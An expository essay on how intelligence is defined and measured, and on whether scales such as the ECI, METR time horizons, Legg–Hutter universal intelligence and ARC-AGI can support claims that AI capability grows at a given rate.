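# Defining and measuring intelligence, and whether a measure can support claims about how fast it grows

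## What must a measure be like before it can give a growth rate?

People use "intelligence" to mean whatever makes a person or machine good at learning, reasoning and solving problems. Psychologists have long scored it in humans, and several organisations now do something similar for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Claims about growth accompany these scores, for example that machine intelligence is growing exponentially, accelerating, stalling or about to explode. A measure must meet stricter requirements to support such a claim than to support a ranking, and how much stricter depends on the claim.

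Two well-known charts of recent AI progress have very different shapes. One plots the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from results on many tests. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The other chart, from the Berkeley research non-profit METR, plots the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if an AI system succeeds at it half the time. The time horizon has grown exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

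The disagreement extends to individual systems. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, has an ECI of 126. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has 150, and Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks later, has 155. On this index, those ten weeks brought about a fifth as much progress as the 32 months before them. GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. Measured by time horizon, the same ten weeks brought nearly one and a half times as much progress as the 32 months.

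Neither organisation has made a mistake, and both measures rank the same system first and the same system last. The charts differ mainly in the vertical axis, and Lewis calls them "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis". When Epoch AI looked for acceleration in April 2026, it took the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which turned the curve into a nearly straight line. Nobody can say which shape is right without knowing whether equal distances on the axis represent equal differences in what systems can do.

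People often confuse two independent questions about intelligence. One is whether it is a single thing that one number could represent. The other is whether its amounts come in equal units and start from zero. The hardness of minerals, which geologists rank by scratching one with another, is a single property with an order but no unit. Decathlon results come in seconds and metres, which are excellent units, but they are not amounts of a single property, so an athlete's total depends on a table that officials drew up to convert them into points.

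### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard vocabulary for units and zeros grew out of a dispute about loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of 19 to settle whether anyone can measure human sensation, but its members never agreed. One member held that a law relating sensation to stimulus is meaningless until someone explains what adding sensations means. The committee had been arguing over a loudness scale by the Harvard psychologist Stevens, who replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that measurement comes in several kinds. A scale's kind depends on how far one can change its numbers and still use them for everything they were good for before.

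An ordinal scale, such as Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, gives only the order of things. Any order-preserving transformation leaves it as informative as before, even if the gaps between values change. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal units and an arbitrary zero. One can multiply every value by a positive constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but a nonlinear transformation would make the units unequal. A ratio scale, such as length, has equal units and a true zero, so the only harmless change is multiplication by a positive constant, as in converting inches to feet. Stevens also listed a nominal scale, which uses numbers only as labels, as on football shirts, and has no bearing on growth.

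*On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) states that, under this classification, one may validly infer from a set of measurements only what stays true under every permitted transformation.

Suppose a room warms from 10°C to 20°C and then to 40°C. In Fahrenheit the readings are 50, 68 and 104, and in kelvins they are roughly 283, 293 and 313. The second rise was twice the first on all three scales, so that is a fact about the room. But the percentage growth depends on the scale. The two rises are 100% and 100% in Celsius, 36% and 53% in Fahrenheit, and 3.5% and 6.8% in kelvins. Only the kelvin percentages describe the heat of the room, because only the kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. Someone with just a thermoscope, an early instrument whose liquid climbs as things get warmer but which has no reliable markings, could report that the room got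 hotter twice, but not which rise was bigger.

Stevens put intelligence scales in the same class as mineral hardness. He described them as "ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales", and thought it unnecessary to define what zero intelligence would mean. That seems right for ranking schoolchildren, but zero has to be defined once somebody quotes a percentage. About 75 years later, *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) illustrates Stevens's types of scale with AI examples, and its example of an interval scale is a capability score that it labels "hypothetical".

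### What each growth claim needs

Growth claims sort themselves by asking which of these transformations would make them false.

| Claim | What the scale must have |
|---|---|
| "This year's system is more intelligent than last year's" | Order |
| "The second gain was larger than the first"; "progress is accelerating"; "each gain is twice the last" | Order and equal units |
| "Intelligence doubled"; "it grows 20% a year" | Order, equal units and a true zero |

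The word "exponential" can describe either of the last two rows, which causes some confusion. It can mean that the gains keep doubling, or that the amount does. A quantity that goes from 1,010 to 1,020 to 1,040 in successive years has doubling gains but grows by only one or two per cent a year. Moving the zero up by 1,000 turns the same values into 10, 20 and 40, which is growth of 100% a year. An interval scale can therefore support the claim that each gain is twice the last, but it can't determine the growth rate.

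News reports confuse a doubling in task length with a doubling in how good AI is. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR's figure was for the doubling of task length. Task length is measured in time, which has a true zero, so it can double. AI can be "twice as good" only if goodness also has a zero point, and the doubling of task length does not provide one.

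Calendar dates have an arbitrary starting point, but the time between two dates is on a ratio scale, so "per year" is sound. The only difficulty is in measuring the amount that is supposed to have grown.

Three hypothetical AI systems, released in successive years, score 10, 20 and 40 on a test. The table shows these scores, then the same scores under two order-preserving transformations.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Yearly gains | Progress looks |
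|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10, then 20 | accelerating |
| Base-2 logarithm of the score | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 1, then 1 | steady |
| 100 minus 1000/score | 0 | 50 | 75 | 50, then 25 | slowing |

The third system beats the second and the second beats the first in every row. If the scores carry only order, nothing in them favours one row over another, and the dispute about whether progress is speeding up is only about notation. Scores in the bottom row also can never reach 100. If the raw score keeps doubling, to 80 and then 160, the transformed score rises only to 87.5 and then 93.75. Someone looking only at the bottom row would conclude that progress in the field was stalling.

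Larroulet Philippi thinks the choice between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse, because researchers often know something about the gaps between points on a scale without knowing that they are equal. For instance, they may be confident that no gap is three or more times as large as any other. This rules out many order-preserving transformations, and some conclusions about amounts still hold.

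In the logarithmic row of the example, a raw point between 10 and 20 is worth twice as much as a raw point between 20 and 40. In the bottom row it is worth four times as much. Anyone who can show that the lower points are worth less than twice the higher ones can therefore say that growth is accelerating, even without a true interval scale. They still can't say that each gain is twice the last, let alone that the quantity has doubled. Lewis similarly concedes that most people would accept that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is much larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States, although democracy has no unit either. Evidence for this limit on the points' relative worth has to come from somewhere other than the scores. For minerals one could look for a second physical test, but for intelligence it is much less clear where to look.

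### From the score to what people care about

Most numbers about AI begin as benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems, for example several hundred mathematics problems with known answers. The score is on a ratio scale, because zero correct answers is a true zero and 20% is twice 10%. If people cared only about correct answers on those particular problems, the score would be enough to give a growth rate.

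They care about something the score reflects only indirectly, and Lewis describes two steps from one to the other. The first goes from the score to the trait that the test picks up, such as a general knack for answering mathematics questions. The second goes from that trait to what people had in mind, such as being good at mathematics. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would say 50% better. If a third pupil gets 3, nobody would say that the gap in maths ability between the top two is exactly double the gap between the bottom two.

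Some measures get through both steps nearly intact. A person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is, with minor quibbles, about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Sprint speed is less suited to measuring footballing ability. It is still on a ratio scale, and faster players are better, other things being equal, but footballing ability isn't proportional to speed. Zidane did not run ten times faster than an ordinary professional, yet if we count titles or lifetime earnings instead, the gap between the greats and the rest can be orders of magnitude. Both approaches rank the players in roughly the same order, but the gaps between players are very different.

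The first step often goes wrong at the ends of a test's range. A system that scores zero may have some ability that even the easiest question is too hard to detect, and one that scores 100% may have more ability than the test can measure. So a score that levels off near 100% is not evidence that the system has stopped improving. The second step can be nonlinear anywhere in the range. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a per cent of reliability may provide nearly all the value, because a less reliable one is useless. In scientific discovery, a system that succeeds one time in fifty might already change a field, and raising its success rate further would matter less.

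Order survives all this if more of the trait always means both a higher score and more of what people care about. The higher scorer then has more of what people care about, even if neither relationship is a straight line. Real links are noisy, so the conclusion becomes "probably more". Lewis asks only for a positive correlation at each step. That is slightly too weak, because the score can still be uncorrelated with what people care about. The overall correlation is guaranteed to be positive only when the squares of the two correlations add up to more than 1, as with two links of 0.75 but not with two of 0.5, which is still a modest requirement.

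Gaps are not protected in this way, even when there is no noise. The size of a gap at the far end equals the gap in score multiplied by the average steepness of the combined curve over that stretch. Two equal gaps in score stay equal only if that steepness is the same for both, so the curve must be a straight line for gaps in general to keep their proportions. For a claim that something "doubled" to carry over, the line must also pass through the origin.

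The bending shows up in real data. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 software tasks and estimated how hard each task was for AI systems from which ones solved it. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

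At the second step, the problem is usually that nobody knows the shape of the curve. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set an ECI record of 174, five points above the previous best. Later that month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index. The five points are evidence that Fable 5.2 is the better system, but nobody can tell from the index how much of the remaining distance to a competent employee they cover, if any.

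In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. A construct is a theoretical quantity, such as reasoning ability, that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. The classic evidence for validity is that scores on tests of the same construct correlate, and do so more strongly than scores on tests of different constructs. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that AI researchers mostly skip this work, and often don't even define the concept they claim to test.

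The complaint is fair, but a benchmark could pass every check of that kind and still be useless for measuring growth rates, because correlations barely change when parts of a scale are stretched or compressed. For the three systems above, the raw scores, which accelerate, correlate at 0.98 with the logarithms, which rise steadily, and at 0.93 with the bottom row, which slows down. Three data points are very few, but a psychologist would be delighted to find a correlation of 0.93 between a new test and the trait itself. Nguyen and Fithian therefore list a separate requirement called comparability, which is whether equal differences between AI systems can be read as equal wherever they fall on the scale. They note that earlier critics of time horizons do not seem to have discussed it.

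## How has intelligence been defined, and can a definition supply a measure?

One way to get equal units is to define intelligence so precisely that the definition supplies them. Speed, for example, is defined as distance divided by time, so it takes its units and its zero from metres and seconds. Most definitions of intelligence are far too loose for that, but a few researchers have written theirs as formulas.

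### Five verbal definitions

The American psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as "what the tests test" in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923). He meant this as a narrow starting point, for use until further observation let psychologists extend it. The journalist Walter Lippmann was more suspicious of the tests, and warned in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922) that numerical results make it easy to mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule.

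Boring compared intelligence to power in the physicist's sense, the work done in a given time. Physicists can measure power on a ratio scale because they have a unit of work. Boring had no unit of mental work and claimed only that the tests measure intelligence roughly. But his definition already mattered for a claim about growth. US army testing had put the average adult's "mental age" at about fourteen, and psychologists spoke as if "mental growth" stopped there. Boring answered that this holds only for intelligence as the tests test it, and that skill and knowledge presumably keep accumulating throughout adult life.

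In the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published a statement, signed by 52 experts, that gave a broader definition of intelligence. It describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Psychologists who take this view often point to the general factor, the single statistical dimension that summarises how scores on different tests rise and fall together.

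The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would also fit machines. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected definitions by psychologists, including Gottfredson's, and condensed them to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They left out the list of mental abilities because, although reasoning and planning help people achieve goals, a machine might achieve them with abilities that humans don't have.

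The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring performance at all. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Pei Wang, another AI researcher, included scarcity in his 1995 definition, which Legg and Hutter quote as the ability "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources".

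Two hypothetical systems, Veteran and Novice, show how much these definitions differ. Veteran was trained at enormous cost on most of the world's text and can do 900 out of 1,000 various office and school tasks on the first attempt. It needs 10,000 practice rounds to play an unfamiliar card game well. Novice has read a few hundred books and can do only 100 of the tasks, but it plays the card game equally well after 50 rounds.

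| Definition | Which system is more intelligent? |
|---|---|
| What the tests test | Veteran on a test made of the 1,000 tasks, Novice on a test made of new games |
| A general mental capability | Unclear: Veteran solves more problems, but learning quickly is also on the list |
| Achieving goals in many environments | Veteran, if most of the environments resemble the 1,000 tasks |
| Efficiency in acquiring new skills | Novice |
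| Adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources | Novice |

The same change to a system can raise its intelligence under one definition and lower it under another, even before anyone chooses a unit. Suppose Veteran's makers double its training data, and it now does 950 of the tasks but still needs 10,000 rounds to learn the card game. Its intelligence has risen under a definition based on performance. Its intelligence at learning the card game may well have fallen under Chollet's definition, because it now starts the game with more knowledge but learns it no faster.

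Legg and Hutter similarly ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns faster but the adult can do more. They think the answer depends on the time allowed. Someone who can solve a hard problem at once is drawing on experience, and someone who solves it by trying a vast number of solutions may need little intelligence. Between these extremes, it depends on how quickly the person learns.

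Legg and Hutter nevertheless leave computing resources out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just for having a smaller brain. That seems right about the word "intelligent", although an engineer would be much more interested in the rat's brain. Legg and Hutter agree that efficiency matters, and propose measuring it separately, as intelligence per unit of computation.

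*Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a blog post whose preferred definition is "efficient cross-domain optimization", also reports a suggestion from the economist Robin Hanson that avoids having to choose. Hanson would describe a system by a production function, which gives its output on a task for each combination of inputs. Veteran and Novice would then have different curves, and which was higher would depend on the amount of training.

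The post also mentions measuring optimisation power in bits, based on how small a target the system hits. Reaching an outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 of the possibilities is worth ten bits, and each further bit halves the target. This measure has a unit and a zero, but someone has to decide what counts as a possibility and which outcomes are better. The scale is also logarithmic, so going from ten bits to twenty doubles the number of bits but makes the target about a thousand times smaller.

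### A formula for achieving goals

Legg and Hutter turned their own definition into an equation. They call the result universal intelligence and write it with the Greek letter upsilon:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent $\pi$ can be anything that receives signals and responds with actions. Each environment $\mu$, such as a game or a puzzle, receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward for $\pi$ in $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.

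The complexity of an environment, $K(\mu)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. An irregular string of the same length usually needs a program about as long as itself. Each environment has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which halves with every extra bit of complexity. The equation multiplies the expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight and adds up the results.

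The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose these particular weights to build in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. People who see 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test expect 10 next, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

A toy version with three environments shows the arithmetic. The numbers are invented, and describing real chess would take far more than ten bits.

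| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat whatever paid last time | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Alternate between two actions | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.8/8 plus 0.5/32, or about 0.116. The chess program scores about 0.001, so by this measure the learner is more than a hundred times as intelligent. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess. It ranks below a very basic agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because Deep Blue fails at everything except chess. An agent that also remembers the previous step ranks above the basic one, and an agent that plans two steps ahead ranks higher still.

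This one-line formula applies to flies, people and programs. An agent's score does not depend on how others do, unlike an IQ, which compares a person with other people. The formula also gives credit for learning, because an agent that quickly works out what an environment rewards will collect more before the rewards run out. Novice might therefore beat Veteran after all in a large collection of simple, unfamiliar environments.

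Nobody can calculate the score, however, because $K$ is not computable: no program can find the shortest description of everything. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, and the definition is good even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. A tester could approximate universal intelligence by running an agent in many randomly generated environments and weighting the results. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but warn that building one is far from straightforward because the measure is "only asymptotically computable".

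### The choice of programming language

The more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The theory defines length relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes every $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, because one can always write a translator from one machine's language to the other's. That constant is harmless in most of complexity theory, but here it appears in an exponent, so ten extra bits divide a weight by 1,024.

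Suppose a new language has chess as a built-in command. Chess now takes 2 bits, and the other two environments in the table take 6 and 8. The learner's score drops to about 0.014 and the chess program's rises to 0.25, which reverses their order. Changing the reference machine therefore doesn't even preserve the order of scores, and until someone chooses a machine, universal intelligence doesn't give a ranking, let alone a growth rate.

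Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is restricted. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how severe the bias can be and called Legg–Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective".

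Leike and Hutter's argument concerns AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. They pick a reference machine that gives this environment, say, 99.9% of the total weight. Under that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

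A similar trick can bring any computable agent close to the maximum, including one that does nothing. The environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the favoured policy, but permanently stops giving reward the first time the agent departs from it. Any other agent therefore risks losing all future reward whenever it tries something new.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should be considered unnatural, but they couldn't find a good definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller had tried to find one by looking at how short a program different machines need to simulate one another, and proved that this method gives no answer. One could require a machine to have short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Sensible machines may well give similar results for most agents, but so far the criteria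 for which machines are sensible have to come from outside the theory.

Some critics reject the weights for a different reason. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but not the appeal to Occam's razor. Even if we should prefer simple explanations when predicting, it doesn't obviously follow that success in simple environments should count for more.

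Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the score could not grow exponentially forever. It looks like a ratio scale, because it is an amount of expected reward and zero means no reward. But Leike and Hutter point out that every agent's score lies strictly between 0 and 1, since some environments reward every agent and others reward none. An agent that scores 0.6, for example, can never double its score. They also mention that it is natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores exactly one half, which would make the most intelligent agent possible less than twice as intelligent as a random one.

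Progress on hard problems barely shows in the score either. Hibbard complained in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) that beyond some level of complexity, all the remaining environments together carry less weight than a single simple one. An agent might succeed in environments with 90% of the weight, then 99%, then 99.9%. Each gain is a tenth of the one before, though the newly learned tasks may be far harder. Counting the nines instead would show steady progress, at 1, 2 and 3. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) fairly describes universal intelligence as a continuous score that in principle improves with more computing power and data, given the right algorithms, but most of the interesting differences between agents can still fall within the last thousandth of that score.

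### Skill per unit of experience

Chollet's definition involves a division, which makes it look more promising as a source of units. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the proposal, quotes Chollet's distinction between intelligence, "which is a process", and skill, which is the output of that process. In simplified form the measure is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation required}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

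Prior knowledge is anything the system has at the start that helps with the task, and experience is the useful information it receives while learning. Generalisation is how far the task goes beyond the situations met in training. A program that stores the right move for every position in noughts and crosses plays perfectly but never has to generalise, so the top of the fraction is zero.

If Novice and Veteran reach the same skill at the card game, but Novice uses 5 units of knowledge and experience and Veteran uses 100, Novice is twenty times as intelligent on that task. "Twice as intelligent" then means reaching the same skill with half as much knowledge and experience. The measure has no upper limit, because the amount of knowledge and experience used can keep shrinking. A growth rate in this measure would make sense in a way that a growth rate in test scores doesn't.

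However, Chollet defines prior knowledge, experience and generalisation through algorithmic information theory, using the lengths of shortest programs. His measure, like Legg and Hutter's, therefore cannot be computed and depends on the choice of reference machine. Someone also has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. If a new system needs half as much experience as the last one for card games but the same amount for languages, the measured yearly growth depends on those choices.

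The practical counterpart is ARC-AGI, a series of tests that people find easy and that Chollet designed to resist memorisation and brute force. The first two versions consist of small puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-2 as a response to systems that had beaten the first version by using more computing power, and reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of its private puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

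These percentages measure skill, however, which is only part of the numerator in Chollet's formula. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. By Chollet's definition, such systems could differ greatly in intelligence despite their similar scores.

The third version comes closer to the definition. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) places a system in an unfamiliar environment and counts the actions the system takes to solve it on first encounter. Its designers considered data, time, computing power and risk as possible costs, but made the "opinionated" decision, as they call it, to use the number of actions to represent them all. A system beats the test when it needs no more actions than people do, on average across all the private environments. Counting actions gives a ratio scale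 and allows people and machines to be compared directly.

When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI systems scored below 1%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that eight months later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, so changing the surrounding software raised the same model's score by almost 30 points.

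The best standard score rose at least 79-fold in eight months, but this doesn't show that intelligence rose by as much. The earliest systems scored at the bottom of the scale, where almost any competence multiplies the score. The test also doesn't account for prior knowledge. Two systems that take the same number of actions get the same result even if one trained on a million times more text or practised on thousands of similar games. Keeping the test environments private prevents a system from memorising them, but doesn't correct for general preparation. By Chollet's own formula, an unknown part of the rise could come from more prior knowledge rather than better use of it.

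*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also raises the worry that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. A system could know more than an educated adult about almost everything and still do badly on the puzzles, or the reverse. One speaker in the 2024 dialogue likewise doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence comes down to efficiency in learning, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. It seems safest to read a high ARC-AGI-3 score the same way, as a sign of intelligence.

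### Keeping up with faster-growing functions

Hibbard wanted a measure that gave harder environments more weight and allowed agents time to learn before they were judged. His measure uses a guessing game between a predictor, which is the agent under test, and an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 simultaneously. The predictor tries to match the evader's choice, and the evader tries to prevent this. The predictor has learned to predict the evader if, after some finite number of mistakes, it matches every time.

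An evader with more computing time can be harder to predict, so Hibbard sorts evaders into levels by how fast their computing time may grow as the game goes on. A predictor's intelligence is the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader. There is no best computable predictor, because for any of them one can construct another that learns to predict all the same evaders and at least one more.

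Hibbard's levels are numbered but not equally spaced. Hibbard suggests starting with 100 levels at which the time limit is constant, rising from 1 step of computation per move at level 1 to 100 steps at level 100. From level 101, the limit grows with the number of the round. By round one million, a predictor has to cope with evaders that take fewer than 99 steps at level 99, fewer than 100 at level 100, and fewer than a million at level 101. Each move up is still worth one point. The score of a predictor that climbs one level a year therefore rises in a straight line, but the line reflects the order in which Hibbard chose to list the functions that set the time limits.

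Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, concede that a one-point difference means little and suggest keeping the game but replacing the numbering. They argue that any method of measuring how fast functions grow can be used to measure, or at least classify, predictors' intelligence by the fastest-growing time limit each predictor can keep up with. They then prove that the real numbers are unsuitable for this purpose.

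To prove this, suppose every function had a real number for its growth, a function that eventually stays above another always had the higher number, and the numbers had no upper limit. We could then pick a list of functions $f_0, f_1, f_2, \ldots$ whose numbers exceed 0, 1, 2 and so on. The function whose value at $n$ is the sum of $f_0(n)$ up to $f_n(n)$, plus one, eventually stays above every function on the list. Its number would therefore have to be larger than every whole number, which is impossible for a real number.

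In this result, real numbers are too coarse only if every step up must add at least some fixed amount. If the numbers may instead have an upper limit, they can rank the running times of computer programs, because there are only as many programs as whole numbers. For example, one could place the constant limits on running time at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the first growing limit at 1. This preserves the ranking, but the steps get smaller and smaller.

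Alexander and Hibbard do want the steps to mean something, so they use ordinal numbers, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. (These are unrelated to ordinal scales, whose gaps are arbitrary.) The smallest ordinal greater than every whole number is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and eventually ω·2. They assign functions to these ordinals, starting with the function that is always 0 and adding 1 at each step, so level 5 is the function that is always 5. Level ω has no previous level to add 1 to, so they define its value at $n$ as the value of level $n$ at $n$, which is $n$. This function outgrows every constant, so a predictor that keeps up with it ranks above every predictor with a fixed limit, whether that limit is a hundred steps or a trillion.

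They count it as an advantage that these numbers reflect how much more intelligent one predictor is than another. But they also describe a second, faster system for matching functions to ordinal numbers. It puts the functions $n+1$, $2n$ and $n \times 2^n$ at levels 0, 1 and 2, which look like equal steps. The slow system puts the first two at ω+1 and ω·2, and doesn't outgrow the third until ω^ω. Both systems agree on the order, but the size of the gaps again depends on which system is chosen.

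Percentages are even more problematic, because multiplication of ordinal numbers depends on the order of the factors. For example, ω·2 is larger than ω, but 2·ω equals ω. So "twice as intelligent as a predictor at level ω" could mean either a higher level or the same one. Like the others, this measure is also impossible to compute, and even on Hibbard's original version, no procedure can always determine which of two predictors ranks higher.

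Samuel Alexander thinks real numbers may be inadequate for measuring intelligence in general, not only for this game. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, he imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing other agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last but all deliberately kept less intelligent than the master. If "significantly" means by at least one point, the designed agents' scores eventually exceed any given real number, so no real number is high enough to be the master's score.

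The argument's weak spot is the one-point step. On a scale with a ceiling, the designs could approach the master by ever smaller amounts, and Alexander's story doesn't specify how large the steps are. The story also relies heavily on eternity. Hibbard notes that, according to current physics, the universe contains only a finite amount of information, and he offers a version of the game for finite machines. In that version, a predictor's score consists of the size of the largest evaders it can always learn to predict and the time it needs to learn them. Ordinary numbers are sufficient for machines that could exist, but it is hard to decide how much a longer learning time should offset success against larger evaders.

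Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, applies a similar argument to rewards. Real numbers have the Archimedean property: any positive amount, added to itself often enough, exceeds any other amount. Some things a person might value lack this property, for instance if no number of small prizes could make up for one large prize. Alexander argues that a generally intelligent machine should have no trouble with tasks that have such rewards, and concludes that traditional reinforcement learning, which uses real numbers as rewards, will probably not produce one. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion about machines goes well beyond it. A system trained with real-valued rewards might still learn to reason about rewards that lack the property, much as people with finite brains do mathematics about infinity. The argument is more convincing as a narrower point about measurement, because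 a score that adds up real-valued rewards, as Legg and Hutter's does, cannot represent a preference for one large prize over any number of small ones.

One can also compare agents without giving them numerical scores. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) treats the comparison of two Legg–Hutter agents as an election in which each environment votes for the agent that does better in it. Mathematical rules determine which groups of voters are large enough to win. The result shows which agent is more intelligent but not by how much, so it can't be used to calculate a growth rate. The rules exist in theory, but logicians have proved that nobody can write down a complete set.

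Even just ranking agents by intelligence assumes that they fall in a single order. Alexander admits that they probably don't, since one agent may be more intelligent than another in some ways and less intelligent in others. He replies that the same is true of humans, and that psychologists study IQ scores anyway.

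## Is human intelligence one ability or many?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. This tendency, called the positive manifold, gives psychologists a reason to rank people on one scale. It is among the most replicated findings in psychology, but psychologists disagree about its cause. If a single ability lies behind all the scores, it makes sense to ask how fast that ability grows, but if several abilities merely tend to go together, each could grow at its own rate.

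### How to extract a general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in 1904, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. At one preparatory school, he compared boys' ranks in four subjects, musical talent and the ability to tell musical tones apart. The table gives the correlations between these ranks, where 0 means no tendency to go together and 1 means a perfect match. The bottom row comes from a modern calculation.

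| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| Loading on the general factor | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Factor analysis is a way to approximate such a table with fewer numbers. With a single factor, each measure gets one number, called its loading, and the product of two measures' loadings should equal their correlation. The loadings for Classics and music are 0.96 and 0.65, which multiply to 0.62, and the observed correlation is 0.63. The six loadings reproduce all 15 correlations to within about 0.06.

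A loading is also the measure's correlation with the factor, so its square is the share of that measure's variation that the factor accounts for. That share is 92% for Classics, 42% for music, and 63% on average over all six measures. Most published percentages come from a related method, which finds the first principal component, the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. For Spearman's table, it captures 68%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives 40–60% as typical of human test batteries.

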